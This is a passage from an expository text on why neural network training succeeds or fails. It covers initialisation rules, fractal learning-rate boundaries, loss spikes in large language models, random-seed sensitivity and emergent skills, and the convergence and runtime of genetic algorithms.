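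The size of the starting weights largely determines these factors at the beginning of a run. In 2010, Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio calculated what that size should be. A unit with n inputs multiplies each input by a random weight and adds the results. If the weights have a variance of 1/n, the sum is typically about as large as one input. Their full rule replaces n with the average of the numbers of inputs and outputs, so that it also suits the gradients travelling backwards. The calculation assumes that a unit passes on its sum almost unchanged, which is roughly true of the S-shaped functions then in use when the sum is small.

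ReLU units, which set negative totals to zero, soon became popular. They halve the average square of the signal at every layer, so its typical size shrinks to about 0.71 times what it was. After 30 layers, the signal is about 0.00003 times its original size. In 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues corrected for this by doubling the variance of the initial weights to 2/n. They reported that a 30-layer ReLU network trained successfully with their rule but made no progress with Glorot and Bengio's. A 22-layer network trained with either rule. Before this calculation, an engineer training the 30-layer network would have seen a flat loss and had little reason to suspect that the initial variance was too small by a factor of two.

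He's rule controls the signal only at the start, because training then changes the weights. Normalisation keeps rescaling the signal throughout training. One common version, RMSNorm, divides the values in a layer by their root mean square, so the pairs 3, 4 and 300, 400 both become about 0.85, 1.13. Skip connections add a layer's input to its output. If the layer alone would multiply a small change by 0.02, the layer with its skip connection multiplies it by 1.02. Together, 50 such layers multiply the change by about 2.7 instead of practically zero.

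Values can still be extreme after normalisation. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of language models, points out that if one value in a layer of 8,192 carries nearly all the signal, RMSNorm can make that value as large as 90. For four of the models, the developers normalised smaller groups of values separately, which lowers this maximum. They found that training became more stable.

### The boundary between success and divergence

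For a simple bowl, a single learning rate separates the runs that converge from those that diverge. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) mapped this boundary for a small neural network with 16 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 units and 272 weights. The training data were 272 random examples with random answers, and each of the two layers had its own learning rate. He trained the network for 500 or sometimes 1,000 steps at every pair of learning rates on a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, which took almost 17 million runs per grid. Every run used the same starting weights and data. He then zoomed in on part of the boundary, doubling the magnification about 50 times.

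Every magnification revealed new detail, with successful and divergent runs finely interleaved. Sohl-Dickstein measured this detail by box counting, which covers the boundary with small squares and counts how many are needed as the squares shrink. Halving the side of the squares doubles the number needed for a smooth curve, which has dimension 1, and quadruples it for a filled area, which has dimension 2. A fractal boundary can have a dimension in between. He found fractal boundaries in all six of his set-ups, which included ReLU units, random batches, a single training example, and a grid that varied the average starting weight instead of a second learning rate. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (Torkamandi, 2025) gives the range of dimensions as 1.17 to 1.98. It gives a dimension of 1.55 for a set-up with random batches, which means that halving the side of the squares multiplies their number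 by about 2.9.

According to Torkamandi, a run counted as converged if its average loss over the last 20 steps was below its starting loss, so a converged run had not necessarily fitted its data. Sohl-Dickstein chose by hand which parts of the boundary to magnify, and he notes that some parts cannot be fractal. For example, if the first layer's learning rate is very small, the problem reduces to linear regression, whose behaviour mathematicians can calculate exactly.

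Torkamandi looked for the same effect in a decoder-only transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, which predicts each piece of text from what comes before it. He trained a model with 95,973 weights to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. He varied two learning rates, one for the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and one for the rest of the network. He counted a run as converged if its losses near the end were steady, were clearly lower than those near the beginning, and averaged below 0.4 on a scale where the first loss was 1.

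The map showed a region of reliable success surrounded by a disordered border. The border's box-counting dimension was about 1.98 in one part, at grid spacings of both 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹¹, and between 1.54 and 1.82 in other parts. These figures are weaker evidence for a fractal than they may appear, because random speckle also has a box-counting dimension close to 2. Some runs on the failing side had not blown up. One completed "To be or not to be" with a string of common words such as "the" and "and", so it had learned something about English but not enough to pass the test.

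Even a simple function can produce a boundary of this kind. Liu (2024), in *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity*, ran gradient descent on x² + 0.2 cos(20πx), a bowl with ripples. For x² alone, the boundary is at a learning rate of exactly 1. With the ripples, Liu kept finding more boundary points as he tested more closely spaced learning rates, up to about four billion of them. A slightly different learning rate moves x to a slightly different place, where the slope may be completely different. The slope is 1 at x = 0.5, for example, but about −11.5 at x = 0.525. When Liu made the ripples so shallow that the curve bent upwards everywhere, the boundary was no longer fractal. Neural network losses usually bend upwards in some places and downwards in others, so fractal boundaries in their training are not surprising.

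The practical consequences are limited to settings near the boundary, where an engineer may have no way to predict the outcome except to do the run, and a change in the tenth decimal place of the learning rate can reverse it. Well inside the region of success, neighbouring settings give similar results. Engineers rarely need to choose a learning rate to more than one or two digits, so they can avoid most of the difficulty by staying well below the lowest rate that causes trouble. The drawback is that, as Sohl-Dickstein notes, the best hyperparameters are typically close to the boundary. The boundary may also move when the random seed, the data or the size of the network changes.

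### Loss spikes in large language models

Companies train large language models on trillions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. The loss normally falls smoothly for weeks, but it can jump within a few steps. Some of these loss spikes disappear on their own, while others ruin the run.

*COPUS* (2026) describes two early cases. Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, had roughly 20 spikes. Each time, the engineers went back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the run) from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. The engineers training Meta's OPT-175B, whose logs the company published in 2022, lowered the learning rate before restarting. They also reduced the threshold for gradient clipping from 1.0 to 0.3. Clipping shortens any gradient longer than the threshold without changing its direction.

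Recent reports vary widely. The developers of *Kimi K2* (2025), which has a trillion weights, said they trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single spike. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) shows one spike in a curve that includes every step after the start. *K2-Horizon* gives much higher counts, including spikes in parts of a run that the engineers later discarded by returning to an earlier checkpoint:

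| K2-Horizon run | Spikes kept | Spikes discarded | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion weights | 65 | 2 | 3 |
| 3.7 billion | 225 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 billion | 403 | 106 | 43 |
| 32 billion | 100 | 5 | 13 |
| 36 billion | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| 375 billion, first phase | 83 | 184 | 29 |
| 375 billion, second phase | 71 | 38 | 11 |

These numbers are not directly comparable with those for other models. K2-Horizon's detector counted any jump of more than five times the usual fluctuation, and half of the kept spikes in the first phase of the largest run lasted four steps or fewer. A curve showing only the final model's history would also have left out 184 of the 267 spikes in that phase.

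The smaller models were not always more stable. The 7-billion-parameter model had almost five times as many spikes as the 32-billion-parameter model, though both received the same data in the same order. The smaller model also had twice the learning rate, which may partly explain the difference.

### What causes the spikes

Sometimes the cause is in the data. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) traces two spikes at the start of a run to passages with very little variety, such as a single token repeated throughout. The developers removed any passage with fewer than 82 different tokens. But the state of the model must matter as well, because when PaLM's engineers fed the data from around a spike to the model at other checkpoints, the spike did not recur.

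Part of that state belongs to Adam, the most common method of computing the updates. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the recent size of its gradients. If the gradients stay small for a while, the estimate shrinks and the steps grow longer, until a previously safe curvature exceeds the limit. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) describes a small transformer with seven spikes that followed this pattern. Each came after the curvature in the direction of the gradient, adjusted for Adam's scaling, had stayed above 2/η for some time. Making the estimate respond faster reduced the spikes, but noise from the random batches still made it hard to predict exactly when a spike would occur.

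Another cause is rounding. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and only the differences between scores affect its predictions, so adding 1,000 to every score should change nothing. But the 16-bit format common in training can represent only multiples of 4 near 1,000, so scores of 1,000 and 1,001 become equal. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) found that Adam can make the scores drift together until rounding errors destroy the run. It compared two runs with 404 million weights whose losses were nearly identical for most of training, until the loss of the run with the higher learning rate began to rise and never recovered.

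In smaller models, less precise arithmetic in the output layer made the failure happen earlier, while 32-bit arithmetic prevented it with all five random seeds tested. Adding a penalty on large scores, called z-loss, also prevented it, as did replacing Adam in the output layer with a simpler method. Chen and colleagues used unusually high learning rates to produce failures in small models, and they caution that spikes in larger models may have other causes. They also studied short spikes in a different set-up, where skipping the batches that triggered them only delayed the next spike.

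Many of the largest models use a mixture-of-experts design, which adds another source of trouble. In this design, a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks, called experts. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) links spikes in the training of a model with 1.6 trillion weights to extreme values in the experts, and its developers suspect that the router made the spikes worse. Returning to earlier checkpoints helped only temporarily. The developers then limited the values inside the experts and, after a spike, had the router choose experts using slightly older weights for a while. Both measures worked, but the developers say they do not fully understand why.

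*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports a spike at a learning rate that its developers had extrapolated from smaller models, none of which had shown the problem. Limiting the values inside the experts left some extreme ones, so the developers penalized the experts' outputs instead. *Motif 3* (2026) avoids hard limits because extreme values might carry useful information.

The router can also cause a stall. In early runs described in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), it distributed tokens more and more unevenly until some experts collapsed, and the loss stopped improving. Lowering the learning rate did not help.

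Loss spikes still have no general explanation. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) reproduces one with only two weights and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2, which has a curved valley of perfect solutions. Starting from a steep part of the valley, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.95 overshoots, and the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The weights then land in a flatter part, where the curvature is below the limit, and settle there. According to the paper, it is an open question whether spikes in large models arise the same way.

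### Preventing spikes and recovering from them

Attention compares a "query" from one position in the text with a "key" from another, and training can become unstable if these comparisons produce very large scores. One common remedy, QK-norm, normalises the queries and keys before comparing them. Kimi K2 describes a different rule, which checks the largest score after every step and, if it exceeds a threshold, shrinks the weights that produce the queries and keys. If the threshold is 100 and the largest score is 400, halving both sets of weights brings the score back to 100. Kimi K2's successful training run is good evidence that the rule works at the settings used. But in a test on a much smaller model, *Musec* (2026) found that a run using the same method diverged when the learning rate was high enough.

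A lower learning rate often helps, but it can also slow training and leave the final loss higher. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) reports both drawbacks in a chemistry model, where a much lower learning rate prevented jumps in the loss from which the model did not recover. The jumps did not occur in networks with fewer than ten layers.

K2-Horizon's developers found that the size of the gradient gave little warning of a loss spike. It helped predict one only in the last ten steps, when the spike may already have begun. Training had hundreds of spikes even though they clipped gradients throughout, so they used a program that checked the loss every 30 minutes and restarted the run from a recent checkpoint if the loss stayed too high.

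Restarting the run did not always work. Near step 199,555 of the largest model's first phase, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run restarted from step 199,500, but the spike returned in almost the same place on most attempts. It disappeared only after the engineers went back to step 196,000. The next serious problem came about a thousand steps later, and the program restarted the run from step 200,500 more than forty times without getting past it. Going back another 500 steps solved it. The developers set no limit on repeated restarts because engineers can tell from the repetition that a checkpoint is bad.

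Some loss spikes need no response. *BioMatrix* (2026), a paper on a model for biology, compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike on data kept out of training and found no meaningful damage. The loss had recovered within a few steps without intervention.

### Instability in reinforcement learning

After learning to predict text, many language models go through reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, a program or another model scores them, and gradient descent makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Because the model produces its own training examples, a bad update also worsens the data for the next update.

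In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team reported that large models trained with GRPO, a popular method of this kind, could collapse, and that going back to an earlier checkpoint and adjusting the hyperparameters often failed to rescue the run. GRPO adjusts the influence of each token according to how much its probability has changed since the model generated it. The team argued that these adjustments are too noisy, especially in mixture-of-experts models. In one such model with 48 layers, a single update changed about a tenth of the experts that the router chose for the same answer, so the probabilities of individual tokens could change sharply. The team found that training was more stable with their alternative, Group Sequence Policy Optimization, which calculates one adjustment for the whole answer.

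## Why the same recipe works with one random seed and fails with another

Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained eight language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. The runs differed only in their starting weights and the order of the data. Each made one pass through about 8.9 billion tokens of web text, using a conventional training recipe.

The table below gives each language model's perplexity, another way of expressing its loss. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. The last column gives each model's score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the final word of a passage.

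| Run | Perplexity on held-out text | Final words correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.00 | 26.7% |
| 2 | 19.02 | 24.8% |
| 3 | 19.09 | 27.4% |
| 4 | 19.10 | 27.2% |
| 5 | 19.65 | 25.8% |
| 6 | 21.62 | 20.9% |
| 7 | 24.39 | 21.4% |
| 8 | 39.51 | 15.2% |

Oskin counts the last three runs as failures. All three still produced models that predict text far better than chance, so an engineer who had trained only run 6 might have taken 21.6 for the best this architecture can do. The signals in the failed models' early layers were less than half as varied as those in the good models. The failed models also scored higher on a measure of how easily a person can tell what activates each unit, so a model that is easy to interpret is not necessarily a good one.

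### Small differences at the start

Researchers have known for decades that starting weights matter. In *Back Propagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions* (1990), Kolen and Pollack trained a network with two hidden units on XOR, a function that a single perceptron cannot represent. They drew the starting weights at random between −r and r and gave each run up to 50,000 passes through the four examples. Few runs failed when r was 0.5 or less. When r was between 2 and 4, the failure rate ranged from 5 to 50 per cent.

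Kolen and Pollack then fixed seven of the network's nine starting weights and varied the other two from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.1. Each resulting map took 40,000 runs. Successes and failures formed intricate shapes, and magnifying one region revealed more detail, much like the fractal boundaries that Sohl-Dickstein later found for learning rates. Even for the easier function OR, two almost identical starting points could lead to networks whose final weights had different signs. Anyone who finds good weights can copy them, so Kolen and Pollack thought this sensitivity didn't matter to engineers. But copying old weights doesn't help when engineers have to train again, as they often do, for example when the data change.

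A tiny difference in a weight can change the result early in training but not later. For example, the loss (w² − 1)² has a single weight and two perfect solutions, w = 1 and w = −1. With a small learning rate, gradient descent goes to 1 if it starts at 0.001 and to −1 if it starts at −0.001. A shift of 0.002 at the start can therefore change which solution it reaches, but after the same shift at w = 0.9 it still goes to 1.

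In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in a 20-layer image network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained the network to a chosen point, copied it, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. Both copies then finished training on the same batches in the same order, so the change was the only difference between them. In some tests the change imitated one extra training step, and in others it was random noise. Its size ranged from 10 per cent to 0.01 per cent of the scale of the starting weights, and in the smallest test only one weight changed.

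At the end, they measured the distance between the two sets of weights. They also measured the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises along the straight line from one set to the other. In the one-weight example, the line from 1 to −1 passes through 0, where the loss is 1, so the barrier is 1. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weights but not the network's outputs, so they measured the barrier again after reordering one copy's units to match the other's. They also compared the signals that the same photographs produced near each copy's output.

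Kwok and colleagues found that changing one weight at the start of training was enough to produce a large barrier. The same changes had much less effect after only 0.5 per cent of training, and by the halfway point only very large changes, about 10 per cent of the starting scale, produced a barrier. Reordering the units did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions, although a better method of matching the units might have lowered them.

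Larger batches, a wider and shallower network, and a slower increase in the learning rate at the start of training all reduced the sensitivity, but the wide network and the slower increase together did not remove it. The comparison with chaos in the paper's title is only approximate, because the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially, whereas in a simple chaotic system it would.

Kwok and colleagues found that networks that had already learned one task were usually far less sensitive when trained on another. Language models were a partial exception. The BERT models with the longest earlier training had the largest barriers on two tests of whether one text follows from or answers another, and a newer model, OLMo, showed a similar effect on mathematics problems.

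These experiments measured whether two runs reach the same solution, not whether they succeed. Kwok and colleagues trained their networks long enough for them to perform about equally well. Training can therefore be very reliable even when it is extremely sensitive to the starting weights, as long as nearly all the solutions it can reach are good.

### Why a fixed seed may not reproduce a run

Even with a fixed random seed, training often doesn't produce exactly the same network twice. Pete Warden, who worked on Google's TensorFlow software, attributes this to the way training divides large sums among many processor cores (Warden, in *Why is it so difficult to retrain neural networks*). The cores finish at slightly different times from one run to the next, so the computer may add the partial results in a different order, and rounding can make the total depend on that order.

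In Warden's example, a computer using 32-bit numbers adds 0.00000005, 0.00000005 and 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, the result is 1.00000012. If it starts with 1, each of the other numbers is too small to change the total, and the result is exactly 1. A training run can involve trillions of such operations, and early in the run a difference in the last digit of one weight may lead to a different solution. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, repeated an earlier experiment in which changing one bit of the starting weights caused as much variation as changing the seed, but he found that the result depended on the length of training.

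Software can force a fixed order of addition, but the cores then have to wait for one another. In one case Warden cites, this and other changes needed for exact repetition lengthened a run from 28 to 105 minutes. Using 64-bit numbers makes differences rarer but doesn't eliminate them. The fixed order also has to be set in every library the training program uses, and a different type of processor may still divide the sums differently.

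### When the seed hardly matters

Jordan trained a standard image network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, and none of the runs failed. After 64 passes through the training data, the average accuracy on 10,000 test photographs was 94.42 per cent, and the best and worst runs differed by only 1.4 percentage points.

Even that small gap was almost entirely luck with the test. Jordan split the test photographs into two halves and selected the quarter of runs that did best on the first half. On the second half, these runs were only 0.02 percentage points better than average, because a network's errors on different photographs were nearly independent. One difficult photograph was classified correctly by 36.2 per cent of the networks and another by 60.7 per cent. If the errors were independent, 21.97 per cent would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83 per cent. Each run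 was therefore like a long series of separate coin flips, some heavily biased, in which luck in the first half does not carry over to the second. On an unlimited supply of similar photographs, the variance in accuracy between runs would be about 20 times smaller than on the test set, with a typical difference of about 0.03 percentage points.

Shorter training produced networks that really did differ in quality. After four passes, their scores spread over 6.6 percentage points, and a network that did well on one half of the test tended to do well on the other.

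Jaraiz, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction*, trained networks to predict the air pressure on a wing section. As in the earlier work, an ordinary network gave similar errors across roughly 300 seeds (the paper gives both 280 and 334). They also tried 468 seeds with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which adjusts the functions applied to its signals instead of ordinary weights. Some of those seeds gave very large errors, even with the best hyperparameters found in a long search.

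Jordan names two exceptions to his finding. The first is unstable training. When he adapted the language model BERT-Large to a new task, some seeds produced better models than others, but with the smaller BERT-Base the differences were mostly luck. Real differences also appeared in the image network when the learning rate became too high, at about the point where average accuracy began to fall. Oskin's failed runs may also be examples of unstable training. The second exception is a test whose examples differ systematically from the training data.

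### Skills that only some seeds learn

A test can differ from the training data only in having longer answers. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to count and to add. In the counting task, the input might be 5 and 9, and the answer 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. Training used sequences of up to 30 numbers, and the test used sequences of 60. For addition, the training lengths went up to 35 and the test length was 40. To make addition easier, they reversed the digits and marked their positions. They trained each model size with 250 seeds for counting and 200 for addition.

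At many sizes, the addition runs fell into two groups: some could handle the longer problems and others almost always got them wrong, with few in between. Averages of such bimodal results are misleading. If half the runs score 90 per cent and half score 0, the average is 45 per cent, but no run scores close to that.

The smallest models never succeeded. On the counting task, single-layer models were nearly perfect at the training lengths, but all failed at length 60, regardless of width. Successful runs appeared abruptly once models had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer. (An attention layer contains one or more heads, each with its own pattern of attention.) Above that minimum, the proportion of runs that succeeded rose gradually with model size.

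When Zhao and colleagues widened the counting models, however, average accuracy first fell and then rose again. The successful runs kept improving as width increased, but fewer runs succeeded at intermediate widths.

Training large language models from hundreds of seeds would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took Qwen2.5, a family of models from Alibaba, replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, and continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question. For each mixture they made 80 such reinitialisations, although an appendix gives 20 for the larger model. With half a billion weights, the results were:

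- With 5 per cent MMLU questions in the mixture, most runs scored close to 0.
- With 10 per cent, one group stayed close to 0 and another reached 25 per cent or more.
- With more than 20 per cent, every run scored around 25 per cent or higher.

Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent, so a score near 0 means the model did not answer in the required form. The two groups therefore differed mainly in whether they had relearned how to answer a multiple-choice question, and only partly in how much they knew. A model with 1.5 billion weights relearned this consistently at 10 per cent. The experiment randomised only the top of a trained network, so it may not show how often networks trained entirely from random weights would fail.

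Larger models were not always more reliable at learning the right rule. Zhao and colleagues also trained models to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" These examples fitted two rules: move the first auxiliary verb, or move the main one. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the second rule produces correct English. Other sentences in the training data favoured one rule or the other. When 90 per cent of these favoured the correct rule, models with three layers mostly scored around 70 per cent on sentences that distinguish the rules. Most models with six layers scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0 because they had consistently learned the wrong rule. The models that scored 0 would do as well as those that scored 100 on an ordinary test made of sentences for which both rules give the same answer.

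### The dispute over sudden capabilities

The average loss of language models usually falls smoothly as the models grow, but performance on particular tests can jump. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described these jumps as emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that most of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers.

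Addition illustrates the second argument. Suppose a model has to get 40 digits right, and each digit has the same independent chance of being correct. If that chance rises from 90 to 99 per cent, the chance that the whole answer is right rises from about 1.5 to about 67 per cent. A researcher who scores only whole answers would see what looks like a sudden new ability, even though accuracy per digit had improved steadily.

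Zhao and colleagues checked whether their two groups came from this effect. For addition, they replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the largest loss on any token of the answer, averaged over the test problems. This number changes smoothly as the model changes, but the runs still fell into two groups. The MMLU results also stayed in two groups when measured by loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single group (p < 0.001). The ordinary training losses of the same models formed a single smooth peak, so they could not be used to tell which runs had learned the skill.

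Zhao and colleagues argue that the jumps appear because researchers normally train only one model of each size. Suppose that successful runs score 90 per cent, failed runs score 0, and the chance of success rises from 40 to 60 per cent between two sizes. The average score rises only from 36 to 54 per cent, but the most likely result of a single run jumps from 0 to 90. In the counting task, they found one seed whose scores jumped between sizes and another whose scores rose almost in a straight line. The same seed does not produce comparable starting weights at different sizes, so each curve was a series of unrelated draws.

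This evidence weakens both positions. Some jumps are not produced by scoring, because individual runs either learn the skill or don't. But a much smaller model than the first one to succeed may also be able to learn the skill with a different seed. Zhao and colleagues did not show that the famous jumps in large models arose this way, since nobody has trained those models from enough seeds to find out.

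### What successful runs learn

The developers of Pythia, a family of language models, published copies saved throughout complete training runs that started from random weights. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds each. In one test, the input was a sequence followed by the same sequence without its last item, and the model had to supply the missing item. They looked for the first saved copy that gave the correct next token the highest probability.

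Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Models also learned at different times depending on the seed, and larger models learned earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive saved copies, usually 1,000 steps apart. Ten successes out of ten are encouraging but statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 69 per cent.

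The jump coincided with a change in the attention heads. Before it, two of the important heads spread their attention almost evenly over the text. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token to be copied. To test whether this change caused the improvement, Baherwani and colleagues ran the older copy of the model with its weights unchanged, but made selected heads attend to the same positions as in the newer copy. Altering up to 16 heads together recovered most of the improvement. The rest of the older model was therefore nearly ready to perform the task, but its heads did not yet attend to the right positions.

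Such tests are called patching. The result is convincing for the prompts Baherwani and colleagues tried, but they had chosen the heads by each head's effect on the same prompt. Different prompts for the same task also became solvable at different times, and only some of the heads were the same across prompts. The models all had fewer than a billion weights, and the tasks were simple.

A smaller experiment helps explain why finding the right positions is difficult. Baherwani and colleagues gave a one-layer transformer 16 random bits and trained it to produce 16 more, each the parity of three of the first 16. The task resembles learning a secret parity, where a nearly correct guess gets no useful feedback. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus between them, as attention heads found the three positions for one output bit after another. The order depended on the random seed. With eight relevant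 bits out of 16, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the heads towards the correct positions, it learned the task in fewer than 1,000 steps.

Adding heads also helped, and Baherwani and colleagues suggest that each head has an independent chance of finding the pattern. If that chance were 2 per cent, at least one head would find it about 15 per cent of the time in a model with eight heads, and about 92 per cent of the time in a model with 128. This would explain why wider models learn more reliably. Adding layers did not have the same effect. On the parity task, models with 8 or 12 layers failed where a one-layer model succeeded.

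### Failed seeds in reinforcement learning

Seeds have long been a serious problem in reinforcement learning, which engineers also use to teach programs to control simulated bodies. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Peter Henderson and colleagues ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running animal, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages differed so much that they could have been mistaken for the results of different algorithms. In an essay from the same year, the Google researcher Alex Irpan described ten runs on the simple task of swinging up a pendulum. Seven worked and three failed, even though all known bugs had been fixed.

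Because the program produces its own training data, early luck can decide whether it learns at all. Suppose it receives a reward, or high score, only after a rare sequence of actions that random behaviour produces once in 1,000 attempts. After 1,000 attempts, there is still a 37 per cent chance that the program has never received a reward and so has nothing to learn from. A run that receives a reward early can start repeating what worked. These figures from 2018 concern small simulated tasks and do not give a failure rate for current systems. Language models that learn from their own answers have the same problem if they never produce a good one.

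### Restarting with a new seed

The usual remedy for an unlucky seed is to try another. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k runs fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Five of Oskin's eight runs succeeded, which suggests that each run has a 5/8 chance of success. At that rate, three runs would include at least one success about 95 per cent of the time. If the chance were 0.1, reaching 95 per cent would take 29 runs.

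Eight runs give only a rough estimate of p. The 95 per cent confidence interval for five successes out of eight extends from about 24 to 91 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance of at least one success, an engineer would need two runs at the upper end of that range and 11 at the lower end. The formula is also valid only if every failure is due to the seed. If a fault in the code makes success impossible, restarting with new seeds will not help.

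Engineers can sometimes raise the chance that a run succeeds by changing the architecture. In *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition*, Keskin (2026) trained a network of simulated spiking neurons to distinguish fast from slow patterns of pulses. The network learned the task with 35 of 50 seeds, and with 49 of 50 when Keskin added 40 units that connected the input more directly to the output. The successful networks were about equally accurate with or without these units. In the failed runs that Keskin followed closely, accuracy stayed at chance throughout.

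The size of the starting weights did not predict which runs would fail, because it was practically the same for every seed, and neither did the size of the early gradients. The exact failure rate is doubtful, however. Without the extra units, 15 of 50 seeds failed, but only two of those failures were among the first 25 seeds, and a separate set of 13 seeds had none. Differences that large are unlikely to be chance, so something other than the seed may have varied between the batches.

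Stopping bad runs early would reduce the computation needed for restarts, but engineers would have to recognise those runs from the beginning. Some of the Pythia models learned a skill much later than others of the same size, so an engineer who stopped every run still failing at the halfway point could discard some that would have succeeded. A failure can also be hard to recognise without other runs for comparison, as with the perplexity of 21.6 in Oskin's sixth run.

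For the largest models, even a second complete run is usually too expensive, so engineers try to rescue a failing run from a saved checkpoint. Kimi K2 was trained on about 1,700 times as many tokens as one of Oskin's runs, and it has about 8,000 times as many weights, although it uses only a small fraction of them for each token. Engineers also cannot measure the success rate p at this scale, because one success in one run is statistically compatible with any rate above 2.5 per cent. The evidence that larger models depend less on the seed comes from models with at most 1.5 billion weights.

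## How genetic algorithms find a solution or get stuck

A genetic algorithm can lose its best candidate, as happened to string B in Mitchell's example. If the algorithm always keeps its best candidate, it is certain to find the best solution eventually, but there is no guarantee of how soon. Even for strings of 100 bits, the average time ranges from about a thousand fitness evaluations to more than any computer could ever perform.

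### Rudolph's theorem

*Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (Günter Rudolph, 1994) proves that the standard genetic algorithm never converges to the optimum, meaning that the probability that its population contains a best string does not approach 1. This algorithm selects candidates in proportion to their fitness and flips each bit with a fixed probability.

The proof depends on mutation, which can flip any bit and so can turn any population into any other in a single generation, although the chance may be tiny. The algorithm therefore always has some chance of finding the best string and, once it has found it, some chance of losing it. If the chance of finding it is 1 in 10,000 in each generation and the chance of losing it is 1 in 100, then in the long run the population contains the best string about 1 per cent of the time.

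If the computer also stores a copy of the best string found so far, it needs to find the optimum only once, and the probability that it has the optimum approaches 1 as the run continues. Rudolph proved this for a stored copy that takes no part in breeding. Many engineers instead use elitist selection, in which the best candidate always survives and can also be a parent, and Rudolph cites earlier proofs that this version converges too. Rescaling the fitness values is a common way to adjust the strength of selection, but *Linear analysis of genetic algorithms* proves that algorithms with the usual kinds of rescaling still don't converge to a population of optimal strings.

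A newer theorem shows how little such guarantees help in predicting how long a search will take. *Evolutionary Adaptive Neighborhood Learning* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm with elitist selection to tune a simple classifier. It proves that, leaving aside solutions too isolated for random search to hit, the chance of still falling short of the best fitness after g generations is at most (1 − ε)ᵍ, where ε is known only to be greater than zero. If ε is 0.01, 459 generations are enough for a 99 per cent chance of success. If ε is 10⁻³⁰, the formula gives about 4.6 × 10³⁰ generations. Rudolph considered convergence of no practical interest, because a computer could also find the optimum by trying every string.

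### How long the search takes

To calculate running times, researchers often study an algorithm with one parent and no recombination. *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (Hwang, Panholzer and colleagues, 2014) describes this algorithm, which starts with a random string of n bits. In each step, the algorithm copies the string and flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n. If the copy is at least as fit as the original, it becomes the new parent.

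Suppose the string has 100 bits and its fitness is the number of 1s. At the start, about half the bits are wrong, and roughly one step in four improves the string. When only one bit is wrong, a step must flip that bit and no other, which has a chance of 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹, or about 1 in 270. Correcting the last five bits therefore takes more than half the total time. The average run takes roughly e·n·ln n steps, or about 1,250 for n = 100. A more precise formula from Hwang and colleagues gives about 1,070. Their results imply that about nine runs in ten take between 600 and 1,700 steps.

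Now suppose that strings with 96 to 99 ones have lower fitness than all other strings, while the string of all 1s is still the best. The search quickly reaches 95 ones and stops improving. It can then improve only by flipping the five remaining 0s in a single step without changing any other bit. The formula in *Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021) gives this a probability of 0.99⁹⁵/100⁵, so the average wait is about 2.6 × 10¹⁰ steps. At a thousand evaluations per second, the search takes about a second when fitness is simply the number of 1s, but crossing this gap takes about ten months on average. About one run in ten crosses it within a month, and one in twenty needs more than two and a half years.

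The search is slower still if the best string has fitness 1 and every other string has fitness 0. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (Doerr, 2020) cites a proof that the search then takes about 1.58 × 2ⁿ steps on average. A trap function is even worse, because it rewards 0s but gives the highest fitness to the string of all 1s. The search ends up at all 0s and then has to flip all 100 bits at once.

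| Fitness of a 100-bit string | Average number of steps |
|---|---|
| Number of 1s | about 1,070 |
| Number of 1s before the first 0 | about 8,600 |
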